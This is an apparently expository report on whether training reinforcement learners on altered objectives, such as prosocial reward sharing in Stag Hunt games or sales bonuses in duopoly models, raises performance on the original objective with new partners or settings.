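# Does Training on an Altered Objective Improve Performance on the Original One in Unseen Settings?

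## The question, and the ways an altered objective could help

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error, guided by numbers, called rewards, that rate what it does. Designers usually train the program on the same measure they will later use to judge it. But training on a different measure sometimes leads to a better score on the original one. In *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017) trained pairs of programs on games in which both players gain most by taking a risk together. In several of these games, a program earned more points for itself when its training reward also included its partner's points.

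It seems odd that a program could score higher by learning to value its partner's points as well as its own. If the designer counts only that program's score, any weight it gives to the partner's points seems bound to waste effort. It is also unclear whether such a gain would hold with partners or scenarios that were absent from training.

### Policies, rewards and returns

A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action in each situation. A reward is the number the learner receives after a step, and the return is the total over an episode, such as one game. Designers often discount later rewards. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward three steps ahead is multiplied by about 0.73. Because both the game and the policy involve chance, designers care about the expected return, which is the average over many episodes.

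Each episode has its own circumstances, such as the level, the starting position and the partners. The training distribution is the mix of circumstances from which training episodes come, and the test setting is the mix on which the designer measures the final score. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses Procgen, a suite of video games with computer-generated levels, as its teaching example. Researchers commonly train a policy on 200 fixed levels of a game and then test it on the full range of levels that the generator can produce.

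A reward both expresses a goal and steers learning. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) works out which goals a sum of rewards can express, and separately treats the case in which the goal belongs to a designer and the learner only receives a signal. Even a reward that expresses the designer's goal perfectly may be a poor signal to learn from. *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) uses one function to score the agent on the designer's behalf and another for the agent to maximise.

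In this report, the original objective is the measure the designer uses to score the learner in the end, and an altered objective is whatever the learner trains on instead. Adding a term to the original objective counts as altering it. Changing the update rule, which is the procedure that turns experience into a new policy, also counts.

### Why an altered objective should not help

Write J_train(π) for the expected return of policy π on the original objective, averaged over the training distribution, with any partners held fixed. Suppose that training on the original objective works perfectly. It then yields a policy π_orig that scores at least as high as every other policy available to the learner. Training on some altered objective yields π_alt, which is one of those other policies (or the same one). Hence

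J_train(π_alt) ≤ J_train(π_orig).

The content of the altered objective plays no part in this. It could be wise, random or malicious, and the inequality would hold.

A slightly stronger result covers the common case in which the designer subtracts a penalty, so that the learner maximises f(π) − βg(π), where f is the original objective, g the penalty and β its weight. Deshmukh, Schwarzer and Niekum (2025), in *Evaluation-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, proved that raising β never raises f, provided that training finds the exact maximum each time. Their own penalty was the error in a forecast of the policy's return, but the proof needs only the form of the expression. Let π₁ be the best policy at weight β₁ and π₂ the best at a larger weight β₂. Each does at least as well as the other at its own weight:

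f(π₁) − β₁g(π₁) ≥ f(π₂) − β₁g(π₂)

f(π₂) − β₂g(π₂) ≥ f(π₁) − β₂g(π₁)

Adding the two lines and cancelling gives (β₂ − β₁)(g(π₁) − g(π₂)) ≥ 0, so g(π₂) is no larger than g(π₁). Putting that back into the first line gives f(π₁) ≥ f(π₂). A light penalty may not lower f at all, and a heavier one lowers it at least as much as a lighter one does.

### Where the argument can fail

The inequality is true by definition, so an altered objective can help only if one of the inequality's assumptions fails. Training may not reach the maximum, the test setting may differ from the training setting, or other agents may respond to changes in the learner's behavior.

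Real training is a search that can get stuck. Sorg and colleagues simulated a bird that could plan only a few steps ahead, and it ate more worms when its reward included a bonus for actions it had not taken recently. A bird that could plan the full eight steps to the farthest worm could not benefit from any altered reward, as the inequality implies.

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyzed one such trap mathematically. A learner picks an output from a list on which the best output earns a reward of 1, a mediocre one earns 0.8 and all the others earn −1. It learns by policy gradient, which shifts the outputs' probabilities to raise the expected reward. In their simplified model, each output has a score that determines its probability, and the score grows at a rate equal to the output's current probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds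 the current average.

Suppose the best output starts at probability 0.01 and the mediocre one at 0.3, with the rest spread thinly over many bad outputs. The average reward is then −0.44, and the mediocre output's score rises about 26 times as fast as the best one's (0.3 × 1.24 against 0.01 × 1.44). The mediocre output therefore displaces the best one, and once the policy produces it almost every time, the gradient nearly vanishes and learning stalls.

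If the designer instead lowers the mediocre output's reward to −1, the policy moves straight towards the best output. Shang and colleagues proved that the time saved grows without limit as the best output's starting probability shrinks. In this model, training on the true reward would eventually reach the best output too, so the altered reward only makes training faster, but speed can be all that matters when the training budget is fixed.

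The same theory predicts harm when the starting policy is different or the error is in the opposite direction. Shang and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, to write answers that satisfied two constraints. When one constraint was much easier than the other at the outset, a model given half a point for each could end up learning only the easy one, while a model rewarded only for satisfying both learned both. *Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports similarly uneven results for learners that use several alternative rewards in addition to the original one. When the researchers removed the alternatives one at a time, they found that every one had helped with a crawling task, but some had made standing or running worse.

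The second assumption, that test and training match, fails whenever a policy fits its training conditions too closely. In an invented example, ordinary training scores 10 points on the training levels and 6 on new ones, while training with a penalty scores 9 and 8. The penalty lowers the score by one point on the training levels, where the inequality applies, but raises it by two on the new levels, where it does not. Changes to training that limit how closely a learner fits its training conditions are called regularisation, and the *Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation* notes that researchers working on generalisation often accept a lower training score in exchange for a higher test score.

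Suppose the learner's partner reacts by learning too. Let J(π, σ) be the learner's return when it plays π and its partner plays σ. Training on the original objective ends at some pair (π_orig, σ_orig), and training on the altered one ends at another, (π_alt, σ_alt). Even if π_orig is the best possible reply to σ_orig, the learner may get a higher return at the second pair, because its partner's policy has changed too.

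An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. A game can have several equilibria with very unequal payoffs, and a learner at a poor one cannot do better by changing only its own strategy. In Peysakhovich and Lerer's experiment, a learner trained on an altered objective drew its partner towards the better of two equilibria. The two had trained together, so the experiment is good evidence for this mechanism but only indirect evidence that it works with partners the learner has not trained with.

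### Measuring a gain

The comparison that matters throughout is

Δ = J_test(π_alt) − J_test(π_orig),

the test score on the original objective after altered training, minus the test score on the same objective after original training. Both learners must have the same amount of experience and the same care in the tuning of their settings, and because training is partly random, both scores should be averages over several runs. A positive Δ means the alteration helped.

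It is useful to split Δ. The generalisation gap of a policy is G(π) = J_train(π) − J_test(π), and substituting it gives

Δ = [J_train(π_alt) − J_train(π_orig)] + [G(π_orig) − G(π_alt)].

If original training found the true maximum and the partners did not change, the first bracket cannot be positive. For test performance to improve, the gap must then shrink by more than the training score falls, as in the invented figures, where −1 + (4 − 1) = 2. A small gap alone is little evidence of good performance, since a policy that acts at random has a gap of about zero. The *Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation* therefore recommends test performance as the main measure, with the gap as a supplement.

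The condition of equal tuning is easy to break. Policy-gradient training commonly includes a small bonus for keeping action choices random, weighted by an entropy coefficient. *High entropy leads to symmetry-equivariant policies in Dec-POMDPs* (2025) reports that standard methods can coordinate with separately trained partners much better than earlier work supposed, if researchers try a far wider range of coefficients than usual. A new objective that beats an ordinary learner with the customary small coefficient may therefore do so because the ordinary learner was badly tuned. The randomness bonus is also an altered objective in the sense used above, so a well-tuned "original" learner is often already training on a slightly altered objective.

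### How new is the new setting?

Unseen settings vary in how much they differ from training. The smallest difference is a new random seed, the number that fixes the chance events of a training run, such as the initial state of the learner's neural network. Running the same code with two different seeds produces two different policies.

Self-play means training or testing a policy with copies of itself or with the agents it trained with. Cross-play means putting together policies that trained separately. For two-player teams A and B, the cross-play score is the average over the two ways of mixing them:

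XP(A, B) = ½ [J(A's first player, B's second) + J(B's first player, A's second)].

*Expected Return Symmetries* (Muglich, Forkel and colleagues, 2025) uses two chess players greeting each other to show how far self-play and cross-play scores can differ. Matching gestures earn 1 and mismatched gestures earn −1. A pair that has settled on the handshake and a pair that has settled on the fist bump each score 1 in self-play, but cross-play between the pairs scores −1. Both pairs found a true maximum in training. So even a new seed can cause severe failure in a game that allows arbitrary conventions, and the ordering from mild to severe is only a rough guide.

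Researchers call this problem zero-shot coordination, which means cooperating well with a new partner from the first encounter, without further learning. Most experiments vary only the random seed between partners, but partners built by real strangers would also run different code. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, tested whether this matters. They built 22 versions of one coordination method, Other-Play, by varying details such as network type and learning-rate schedule, and trained each version with eight seeds on the cooperative game Yokai. Eleven versions played well enough to keep. Policies from the same version averaged 4.89 points together and policies from different versions 4.85, a difference well within the margin of error. This is reassuring for one method in one game. But a single team chose all the variations and excluded half of them,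 so versions written by engineers who had never spoken to each other might differ more.

Held-out partners are a harder test when they were not produced the same way as the learner. They can be humans or programs trained for other goals, and they may not share the learner's training method. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) keeps each game familiar but replaces the co-players with unfamiliar ones. On this test, learners trained on shared rewards did worse overall than selfish ones.

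New levels change the agent's surroundings rather than the other agents it encounters. How hard they are depends on where they lie relative to the training levels. *Inferring Behavior-Specific Context Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) distinguishes interpolation, where test conditions fall within the training range, from extrapolation, where they fall outside it. A robot that trained on floors with friction between 0.2 and 0.8 interpolates at 0.5 and extrapolates at 1.2. Procgen's test levels come from the same generator as its training levels, so they are an easier test than a move from a simulator to a physical robot.

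A new game is the hardest kind of unseen setting, and transfer to one is sometimes impossible. The games in Melting Pot can differ in what a player observes and which actions it can take, so a policy trained on one game may not run in another. More generally, no theorem guarantees success in every unseen setting, because one can always construct a test setting where nothing learned in training is useful. Every positive result depends on some similarity between training and test, whether or not the researchers state it.

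### Changing the objective or changing the practice

A designer can try to raise a learner's test score by changing the situations it trains on while keeping the objective the same. In *OvercookedV2* (2025), a study of a cooperative cooking game, researchers collected situations that arise when separately trained agents play together and started self-play episodes from them. The agents still trained only in self-play and on the same reward. *Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2025) describes a procedure that selects challenging combinations of layout and co-player for training, and learners trained this way beat the alternatives on five test layouts. If such methods succeed, they show that the original training situations were too narrow, but not whether the original objective was a poor one to train on.

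Changing what a model practices on can also make its training scores misleading. *CircuitLens* (2026), a method for choosing the mathematics problems on which a language model trains, gives an extreme case.

The training set on which the model ended with the lowest reward, 0.265, produced the best result on GSM8K, a benchmark of school word problems. The set with the highest reward, 0.775, produced a worse result than randomly chosen problems on a harder competition benchmark. Across all runs, the correlation between training reward and test accuracy was −0.18. This may be partly because the model earns less reward on hard problems but has more to learn from them. Training rewards on different material are not comparable, which is another reason to judge by Δ alone.

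Some changes can be seen as changing either the environment or the objective. Other-Play randomly relabels the game for each agent in every training episode, so that a private convention such as the fist bump no longer earns reward. This can be described as ordinary self-play in a modified environment. Muglich and colleagues instead write it as a new objective, the average cross-play score between a policy and its relabelled versions, and under that description it counts here as an altered objective.

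## One learner that values its partner's reward: Stag Hunt games

A simple way to alter a learner's objective is to add its partner's reward to its own, and the Stag Hunt is a simple game in which doing so can increase the learner's own reward. Two players each decide, without seeing the other's choice, whether to hunt a stag or forage for mushrooms. Two hunters catch the stag and eat well, but the stag gores anyone who hunts alone. Foraging brings a modest meal at no risk. Peysakhovich and Lerer asked what a designer should do if they control only one player and care only about that player's reward.

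In each cell below, the learner's reward comes first and its partner's second.

| | Partner hunts | Partner forages |
|---|---|---|
| **Learner hunts** | h, h | g, c |
| **Learner forages** | c, g | m, m |

The game is a generalised Stag Hunt if h > c ≥ m > g. Hunting together then gives the highest reward, hunting alone gives the lowest, and foraging gives at least as much when the partner hunts as when the partner also forages.

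The game has two equilibria in which neither player randomises. In the first, both hunt, and a player who switches to foraging reduces their own reward from h to c. In the second, both forage, and a player who switches to hunting reduces their own reward from m to g. Both players prefer the first equilibrium.

### The threshold for hunting

Suppose an agent puts probability p on its partner hunting. Hunting then earns ph + (1−p)g on average, and foraging earns pc + (1−p)m. The two are equal at

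p* = (m − g) / (h − c + m − g),

and the agent does better by hunting whenever p is above p*. With h = 2, c = m = 1 and g = −2, the threshold is 3/4, so a selfish agent hunts only if it thinks its partner will hunt with probability at least 0.75.

A prosocial agent i instead maximises

U_i = (1−α)R_i + αR_j,

where R_i is its own reward, R_j is its partner's and α is the prosocial weight. An agent with α = 0 is selfish, one with α = 0.5 weighs both rewards equally, and one with α = 1 ignores its own reward.

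At α = 0.5 the two matched outcomes keep their values of 2 and 1, but the mismatched ones change. Hunting alone costs the agent 2 and gives its partner 1, so the agent values it at −0.5 instead of −2. Foraging beside a hunter is also worth −0.5 instead of 1, because the partner's injury now counts. Hunting has become less frightening and foraging less attractive. In general,

p* = [(m − g) − α(c − g)] / (h − c + m − g),

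which here gives 1.5/4, or 0.375.

This protection holds however low g, the payoff for hunting alone, is. The selfish threshold climbs towards 1 as g falls, but at α = 0.5 the threshold stays below one half in every generalised Stag Hunt, because p* < 1/2 reduces to m < h. An agent with α = 0.5 that starts out thinking its partner equally likely to hunt or forage will therefore hunt.

### Basins of attraction

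In the simplest model of learning, each agent makes its best choice given p, its current estimate of the probability that its partner will hunt. It then raises p if its partner hunted and lowers it if its partner foraged. If both agents start above their thresholds, they hunt, grow more confident in each other and keep hunting. If both start below, they keep foraging. If only one starts above, it hunts while the other forages, so the hunter's p falls and the forager's rises. The outcome then depends on whose p crosses its threshold first.

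The basin of attraction of an equilibrium is the set of starting points from which learning ends there. If starting beliefs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the payoffs above give these shares:

| Pair | Joint hunting is certain | Depends on who switches first | Joint foraging is certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both selfish | 6% | 38% | 56% |
| One selfish, one with α = 0.5 | 16% | 56% | 28% |
| Both with α = 0.5 | 39% | 47% | 14% |

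Making one agent prosocial halves the set of starting points from which the pair is certain to forage, but the outcome from the points removed is uncertain, not certain hunting. The starting points that newly guarantee hunting are ones where the outcome was already uncertain. Suppose both agents start with a belief of 0.5 and adjust their beliefs at the same speed. The prosocial agent hunts at first, but it stops once its belief has fallen by 0.125, before its partner's belief has risen by the 0.25 needed to start hunting, so the pair ends up foraging. With α = 0.8, the prosocial agent's threshold drops to 0.15, and it keeps hunting long enough for its partner to join in.

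Peysakhovich and Lerer proved (Theorem 1) that in a generalised Stag Hunt, the set of starting points that lead to joint hunting grows as either player's α increases. They also proved that, for some value of α above 0 and at most 1, one player with that α is enough to guarantee joint hunting from any starting point where neither player is already certain of the other's choice.

Setting p* to zero gives the level, α = (m − g)/(c − g). When c = m, as in the worked example, the level is 1, so only a wholly selfless agent provides the guarantee. With h = 4, c = 3, m = 1 and g = 0, it is 1/3, because an agent that hunts while its partner forages loses only 1 point compared with foraging and raises its partner's reward by 2.

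A corollary extends the theorem to symmetric two-player games with more than two options. It requires that both players choose the same option in every non-random equilibrium, and that the game limited to any two options is a generalised Stag Hunt. Both players then rank the equilibria in the same order, and one sufficiently prosocial player leads the pair to the best one.

The size of a basin also depends on how the agents learn. *Individual and Cultural Learning in Stag Hunt* compares belief-based learning with cultural learning in a version of the game. It finds that as the stakes grow without limit, cultural learning always reaches an efficient equilibrium and belief-based learning never does. The theorem's direction may hold for other learners, but the percentages in the table should not.

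### From two players to five

To test whether reinforcement learners behave this way, Peysakhovich and Lerer trained pairs by policy gradient on the matrix game with h = 2 and c = m = 1, varying g and setting each α to 0 or 0.5. Each pair played 400 rounds, and the researchers averaged behavior in the last 50 rounds over 300 pairs. Selfish pairs did badly when the reward for hunting alone was low. Making one agent prosocial raised the rate of joint hunting almost as much as making both prosocial, though it did not guarantee success.

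Wang, Beliaev and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting*, later tested selfish learners on the same payoffs with a different algorithm, deep Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action. Over 1,024 runs, selfish pairs reached joint hunting 25.4% of the time at g = −2, 8.6% at g = −6 and never at g = −10. These rates are below the upper bound that Tang, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization*, derived for policy gradient with random starting policies. In the notation used here, the bound is 1 − p*², or about 44%, 23% and 16% for the three values of g.

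With more players, the effect of one prosocial agent depends on who plays with whom. Peysakhovich and Lerer put five agents on networks, where each agent chose one action per round, played it against all its neighbours and received the average reward. On a star network, four agents each played only with a central agent, and making that central agent prosocial greatly improved outcomes. On a fully connected network, even several prosocial agents could fail to help.

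The threshold may explain this. An agent at the edge of the star has one neighbour, so once the centre hunts reliably, hunting is its best reply. In the fully connected group each agent has four neighbours, and at g = −6 a selfish agent's threshold is 7/8, so hunting is its best reply only if all four hunt. Even if three prosocial agents always hunt, each of the two selfish agents does better not hunting until the other hunts. Wang and colleagues' selfish learners also did worse in larger fully connected groups at g = −6, reaching joint hunting in 7.8% of runs with three players and 5.1% with four.

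The weak-link game gave the same discouraging result. Each player chooses how much effort to make, which lowers their own reward, and the group's output depends on the lowest effort anyone makes. Extra effort from most of the group achieves nothing while one player holds back, so adding prosocial agents may not help until almost every player is prosocial.

### Grid games and Pong

In a matrix game the risky option is a single action, but the next experiments required agents to learn whole policies on a 5×5 grid. In the grid Stag Hunt, a plant was worth 1 point, catching the stag together earned each agent 5, and meeting it alone carried a penalty of g. In Harvest, an agent earned 1 point for picking a young plant. If it waited for the plant to mature, both agents could earn 2, but the other might pick it first. In Escalation, each agent earned a point for every marked square they stepped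 on together, and if one broke the streak, the other lost points in proportion to how long it had lasted.

Peysakhovich and Lerer trained agents for 200,000 episodes on each of the first two games and 500,000 on Escalation. In all three games, a prosocial learner paired with a selfish partner earned more for itself than a selfish learner did with the same kind of partner. The effect was weakest in the grid Stag Hunt.

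They then turned the Atari game Pong into a coordination problem that agents had to learn from the screen image. Each hit of the ball earned both players a point. If a player let the ball pass, the game ended and the other player received a penalty that grew with the length of the rally. Over 380,000 training games, prosocial rewards again helped the players towards the better outcome.

In Harvest, keeping plants young for longer did not change the rewards at either equilibrium, but it changed how many policies successfully waited for a plant to mature, and therefore how easily agents learned one. The payoff matrix does not show this effect.

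Yasir, Howes and colleagues (2024), in *Environment Complexity and Nash Equilibria in a Sequential Social Dilemma*, trained selfish agents on eight versions of the grid Stag Hunt with rewards of 25 for joint hunting, 2 for foraging and −1 for hunting alone. By the formula above, an agent should hunt if it thinks there is at least a 12% chance that its partner will. Yet in three versions, all with a randomly moving stag, the agents almost always ended up foraging. They did learn to hunt in a fourth version where the stag also moved at random. A prosocial reward would lower the 12% threshold, but that may not be enough when agents rarely manage to meet at the stag.

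Other researchers have found that related changes also help, sometimes more than sharing rewards does. *Theory of Mind with Guilt Aversion Facilitates Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gave agents a social preference against letting a partner down. In its grid Stag Hunt, agents without social preferences learned to catch hares alone if they started near hares, while agents with social preferences learned to cooperate whether they started near hares or the stag.

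Tang and colleagues report a result less favourable to reward sharing. Their method trains pairs of agents on many random variations of the reward, tests each pair on the original reward, and trains the best pair further on the original. In a modified grid Stag Hunt, this method outperformed training both agents on their summed rewards.

They also tried a two-player version of the online game Agar.io, in which cells grow by swallowing smaller ones, including each other. In the harder of two settings, where losing mass carried no penalty, ordinary learners averaged 3.3 on the original reward. Agents trained with shared rewards and no bonus for eating each other averaged 5.1. Agents trained without the bonus but with separate rewards averaged 6.0, and further training on the original reward raised this to 8.9. An altered objective helped here, but most of the gain did not require either agent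 to value the other's reward. The designer also controlled both players, which makes the problem easier than the one Peysakhovich and Lerer studied.

### Partners that do not learn

Peysakhovich and Lerer's two agents learned by playing each other, so the learner could gain by changing what its partner learned. (The partner responded to the learner's actions and had no knowledge of its preferences, which can have strategic effects of their own.)

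If the partner hunts half the time whatever the learner does, the learner in the worked example earns an average of 0 by hunting and 1 by foraging. The selfish agent therefore forages, but the agent with α = 0.5 hunts because the partner's probability of hunting, 0.5, is above that agent's threshold of 0.375. This agent earns one point less on average than the selfish one.

Against any fixed partner that hunts with probability between 0.375 and 0.75, the prosocial agent does worse, and outside that range the two agents act alike. The prosocial weight therefore never improves the agent's performance against a fixed partner, as the inequality for perfect training implies. Peysakhovich and Lerer acknowledge in a footnote that prosocial behavior relies on a partner that can adapt.

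A designer might instead train a pair, freeze the learner's policy and deploy it with new partners, a setup the experiments did not test. Prosocial training would more often produce a policy that hunts, but at these payoffs, always hunting earns more than always foraging only if more than three quarters of the new partners hunt.

*Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) comes closer, though it varied the agents' aversion to risk, not their concern for each other. In its dynamic Stag Hunt, the least risk-averse pairs learned to hunt stag and earned a team return near 60, while the most risk-averse pairs settled for hare and earned about 20. When the researchers perturbed the partner's behavior, the stag hunters lost a much larger share of their return than the cautious pairs did. But the stag hunters would have to lose about two thirds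 of their return to fall below what the cautious pairs earned without the perturbation, so a large proportional loss does not by itself make hunting stag the worse policy.

*The Price of Paranoia* (2026) tested a change in the update rule against an opponent that kept drawing new random strategies. It reports that a risk-seeking learner hunted steadily, whereas an ordinary one hunted about 63% of the time. Because the opponent played randomly, steady hunting could not have made it more cooperative. A high rate of hunting is good for the learner only if the payoffs justify the risk.

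Altered rewards may help an agent more with unfamiliar partners if the designer gives them to its training partners. In *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2023), an agent trained against partners with varied social preferences scored 0.876 with unfamiliar partners in a Stag Hunt, compared with 0.856 for one trained against selfish partners. The advantage was small and disappeared under another training method, where agents trained against varied partners scored 0.830 and those trained against selfish ones scored 0.847.

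### Games that break the inequalities

The theorem also depends on players having no incentive to forage while their partner hunts. Suppose h = 2, c = 3, m = 1 and g = 0. Foraging now gives a selfish player a higher reward whatever its partner does, which makes the game a Prisoner's Dilemma. A learner with α = 0.5 still prefers to hunt, even when its partner forages, because it values that outcome at 1.5 and joint foraging at 1. Its selfish partner learns to forage and gets 3, while the learner gets 0 instead of the 1 it would have earned by foraging too. The partner's continued learning doesn't help here, because the partner learns to exploit the learner. Unfamiliar co-players pose the same danger in Melting Pot.

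Peysakhovich and Lerer warn that raising α can backfire in any game where some of the choices break the Stag Hunt conditions. Above 0.5, an agent may make sacrifices that reduce the pair's total reward. At α = 0.9, it would give up 5 points of its own to give its partner 1. Keeping α at or below 0.5 prevents such sacrifices, but the learner can still lose reward in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where its sacrifice raises the pair's total from 2 to 3 and only the partner benefits.

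One way to resolve a social dilemma is to alter every agent's rewards. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) has all the agents exchange a fixed share of their rewards and raises that share until their policies change from selfish to collective. But a designer who controls only one learner cannot impose this exchange on the others.

Even when every agent has social preferences, the gains can be very uneven. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) studied Clean Up, a game in which someone must do unrewarded cleaning before anyone can harvest apples. With social preferences built into the agents' rewards, the two poorest agents did 84% of the cleaning under one form of preference and all of it under another. The group's total reward was high, but a designer responsible for only one of those two agents would have benefited little from it.

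## Altered preferences that change what rivals do

A prosocial learner in the Stag Hunt can help its partner reach the better of two equilibria. Many games have only one equilibrium, but an altered objective can still raise a player's true payoff in them, because changing what one player wants changes how both play, which moves the equilibrium. In the economics paper *What to maximize if you must*, Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007) proved that in almost every game of the kind they study, and for almost any way of distorting a player's preferences, some amount of distortion increases the player's true payoff.

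### Two firms and a sales bonus

Suppose two firms sell the same product. If firm i sells x_i units and its rival sells x_j, each unit brings in 12 − x_i − x_j more than it costs to make, so firm i's profit is

π_i = (12 − x_i − x_j)x_i.

For any given x_j, firm i's profit is highest at x_i = (12 − x_j)/2. If both firms maximise profit, then in the only equilibrium each sells 4 units and earns 16.

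Now suppose firm i's owner, who still cares only about profit, trains a learner to run the firm and rewards it with the profit plus 3 for every unit sold. For any given quantity the rival sells, this learner sells 1.5 units more than a profit maximiser would. A rival that knows this sells less. In the new equilibrium, firm i sells 6 units and the rival sells 3, and firm i's profit, not counting the bonus, rises to 18.

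If the rival cannot tell that anything has changed, it keeps selling 4 units. The learner then sells 5.5 and earns 13.75, less than it would have earned with no bonus.

The rival's owner can offer a bonus too. If each owner picks the best bonus given the other's, both choose 2.4 per unit, and each firm earns 11.52.

| Firm i maximises | Rival | Firm i sells | Rival sells | Firm i's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
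| Profit | Maximises profit | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Profit + 3 per unit | Maximises profit and knows firm i's objective | 6 | 3 | 18 |
| Profit + 3 per unit | Keeps selling 4 | 5.5 | 4 | 13.75 |
| Profit + 2.4 per unit | Maximises profit + 2.4 per unit; both know | 4.8 | 4.8 | 11.52 |
| Profit | Maximises profit + 2.4 per unit; both know | 3.2 | 5.6 | 10.24 |

Neither owner drops the bonus because an owner who returns to plain profit while the other keeps the bonus earns even less than 11.52 (last row). The owners are in a Prisoner's Dilemma in which they choose objectives instead of actions.

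### Why a small distortion pays

Heifetz and colleagues write a player's perceived payoff as its true payoff plus a distortion:

U_i = π_i(x_i, x_j) + B_i(x_i, x_j, τ).

The number τ sets the amount of distortion, and B_i is zero when τ is zero. In the duopoly, B_i is τx_i. If B_i is τπ_j instead, the player is altruistic when τ is positive and spiteful when it is negative.

Let f(τ) be player i's true payoff in equilibrium when i has distortion τ and the rival has none. As τ rises from zero, f changes at the rate

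f′(0) = (∂π_i/∂x_i)(dx_i/dτ) + (∂π_i/∂x_j)(dx_j/dτ).

The first term is the direct effect of the player's own change in behavior. The player was already making its best choice at the original equilibrium, so ∂π_i/∂x_i is zero there and the term vanishes. The second term is the effect of the rival's change in behavior. It need not vanish, because the rival was maximising its own payoff, not player i's. In the duopoly, each extra unit the rival sells lowers firm i's profit by 4, and the rival sells a third of a unit less for each point of bonus, so f′(0) is 4/3.

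A small bonus raises firm i's profit much more when the rival responds than it lowers that profit when the rival doesn't. With a bonus of τ, firm i earns 16 − τ²/4 if the rival stays at 4 units and 16 + 4τ/3 − 2τ²/9 if the rival responds. A bonus of 0.1 therefore lowers profit by 0.0025 in the first case and raises it by about 0.13 in the second. The gain when the rival responds is largest at τ = 3 and disappears at τ = 6.

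Here, "almost every" means that the combinations of game and distortion for which the second term is zero form a negligible set, like the points on a line within a plane. One exception is a market in which the rival's sales do not affect firm i's price.

### Which way to distort

The theorem guarantees that some amount of distortion helps, but that amount may be negative. If a little altruism raises a player's payoff, a little spite usually lowers it, so a designer who picks the wrong direction is likely to make the player worse off.

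Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *The dynamic evolution of preferences*, worked out the direction of the alteration for a family of duopolies in which firm i's profit is π_i = (α − bx_j − x_i)x_i. Each firm's sales hurt the other when b is positive and help it when b is negative. They require b to lie between −1 and 1. The example above is the limiting case b = 1, where the formulas for the sales bonus still hold. For moderate values of b, if each firm picks the best weight to put on the other's profit, both settle on −b/(2 + b).

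With α = 12 and b = −0.4, that weight is 0.25, so both firms become somewhat altruistic and each one's profit rises from 56.25 to 57.6. With b = 0.25, the weight is −1/9, so both firms become spiteful and each one's profit falls slightly, from 28.44 to 28.35. So a prosocial reward is the right alteration in only some games, even for a designer who controls one player and can count on the other to respond.

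The proof also assumes that players choose from a continuous range of actions, so that a small distortion produces a small change in play. They must play an equilibrium without randomising, and that equilibrium must not lie at either end of the range. The Stag Hunt breaks the first condition because it has only two actions, so a slight prosocial weight changes the agent's choice only if its belief is already close to the threshold for hunting.

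Infinitely repeated games typically have a continuum of equilibria, and it is unclear which one the players would move to after a small distortion. Many multi-step games between learning agents also have more than one equilibrium, so the theorem is a weaker guide to them than to the duopoly.

### From commitment to managers' pay

The idea behind the theorem is much older. Heifetz and colleagues trace it to Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), which discusses how a player can gain by committing to a decision rule, even one that looks contrary to its interests. Firm i in the duopoly would like to announce that it will sell 6 units, but a profit maximiser would have no reason to keep its word once the rival was selling 3, because selling 4.5 would then earn more. Giving the decision to someone who wants to sell 6 makes the announcement credible.

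Economists studying strategic delegation applied this to companies. In 1985, John Vickers analysed managers rewarded for output. Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, studied owners who reward a mixture of profit and sales revenue. In their model, the owners first choose contracts, and the managers, who know each other's contracts, then choose quantities. When the companies have identical costs, profits are the same as in the example above, at 16 each with profit-maximising managers and 11.52 each with the contracts the owners choose. If a unit costs 12 to make and the price would be 24 if nothing were on sale, the chosen contract puts a weight of 0.8 on profit and 0.2 on revenue. Revenue doesn't include production costs, so the manager acts as if each unit cost 2.4 less to make, which has the same effect as a bonus of 2.4 per unit.

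The direction reverses when firms selling different products compete on price. A firm that raises its price encourages its rival to do the same, so each owner penalises sales to make the manager less aggressive. Both firms then earn more than they would with profit-maximising managers. Sklivas (1987), in *The Strategic Choice of Managerial Incentives*, also found that delegation moves quantity competition closer to perfect competition and price competition closer to collusion.

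Adding rivals eventually weakens the incentive to distort managers' objectives. Fershtman and Judd proved that managers become profit maximisers as the number of firms competing on quantity grows without limit. With the demand used here, the equilibrium bonus is 2.4 for two or three firms, about 1.07 for ten and 0.12 for a hundred.

Fershtman and Judd also consider a rival that cannot be manipulated. Suppose the rival's owner signs a contract that fixes output at 4 units whatever happens. Firm i can then do no better than sell 4 itself, and both earn 16. A rival that expects firm i to use a sales bonus therefore has a reason to sign such a contract. The contract is less attractive when demand is uncertain, because the manager could not adjust output as demand changed. But the example shows that firm i's gain can come at the expense of the rival whose response makes it possible. In the duopoly,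 that rival's profit falls from 16 to 9.

### When preferences are hidden

Heifetz and colleagues mainly studied how preferences evolve. In their model, people with different preferences meet at random and play the game, and preferences that bring higher true payoffs spread. When players can observe each other's preferences, the population does not converge to people who maximise their true payoff. In the duopoly, it converges to the altered preference with the bonus of 2.4, although everyone would earn more if nobody had a bonus.

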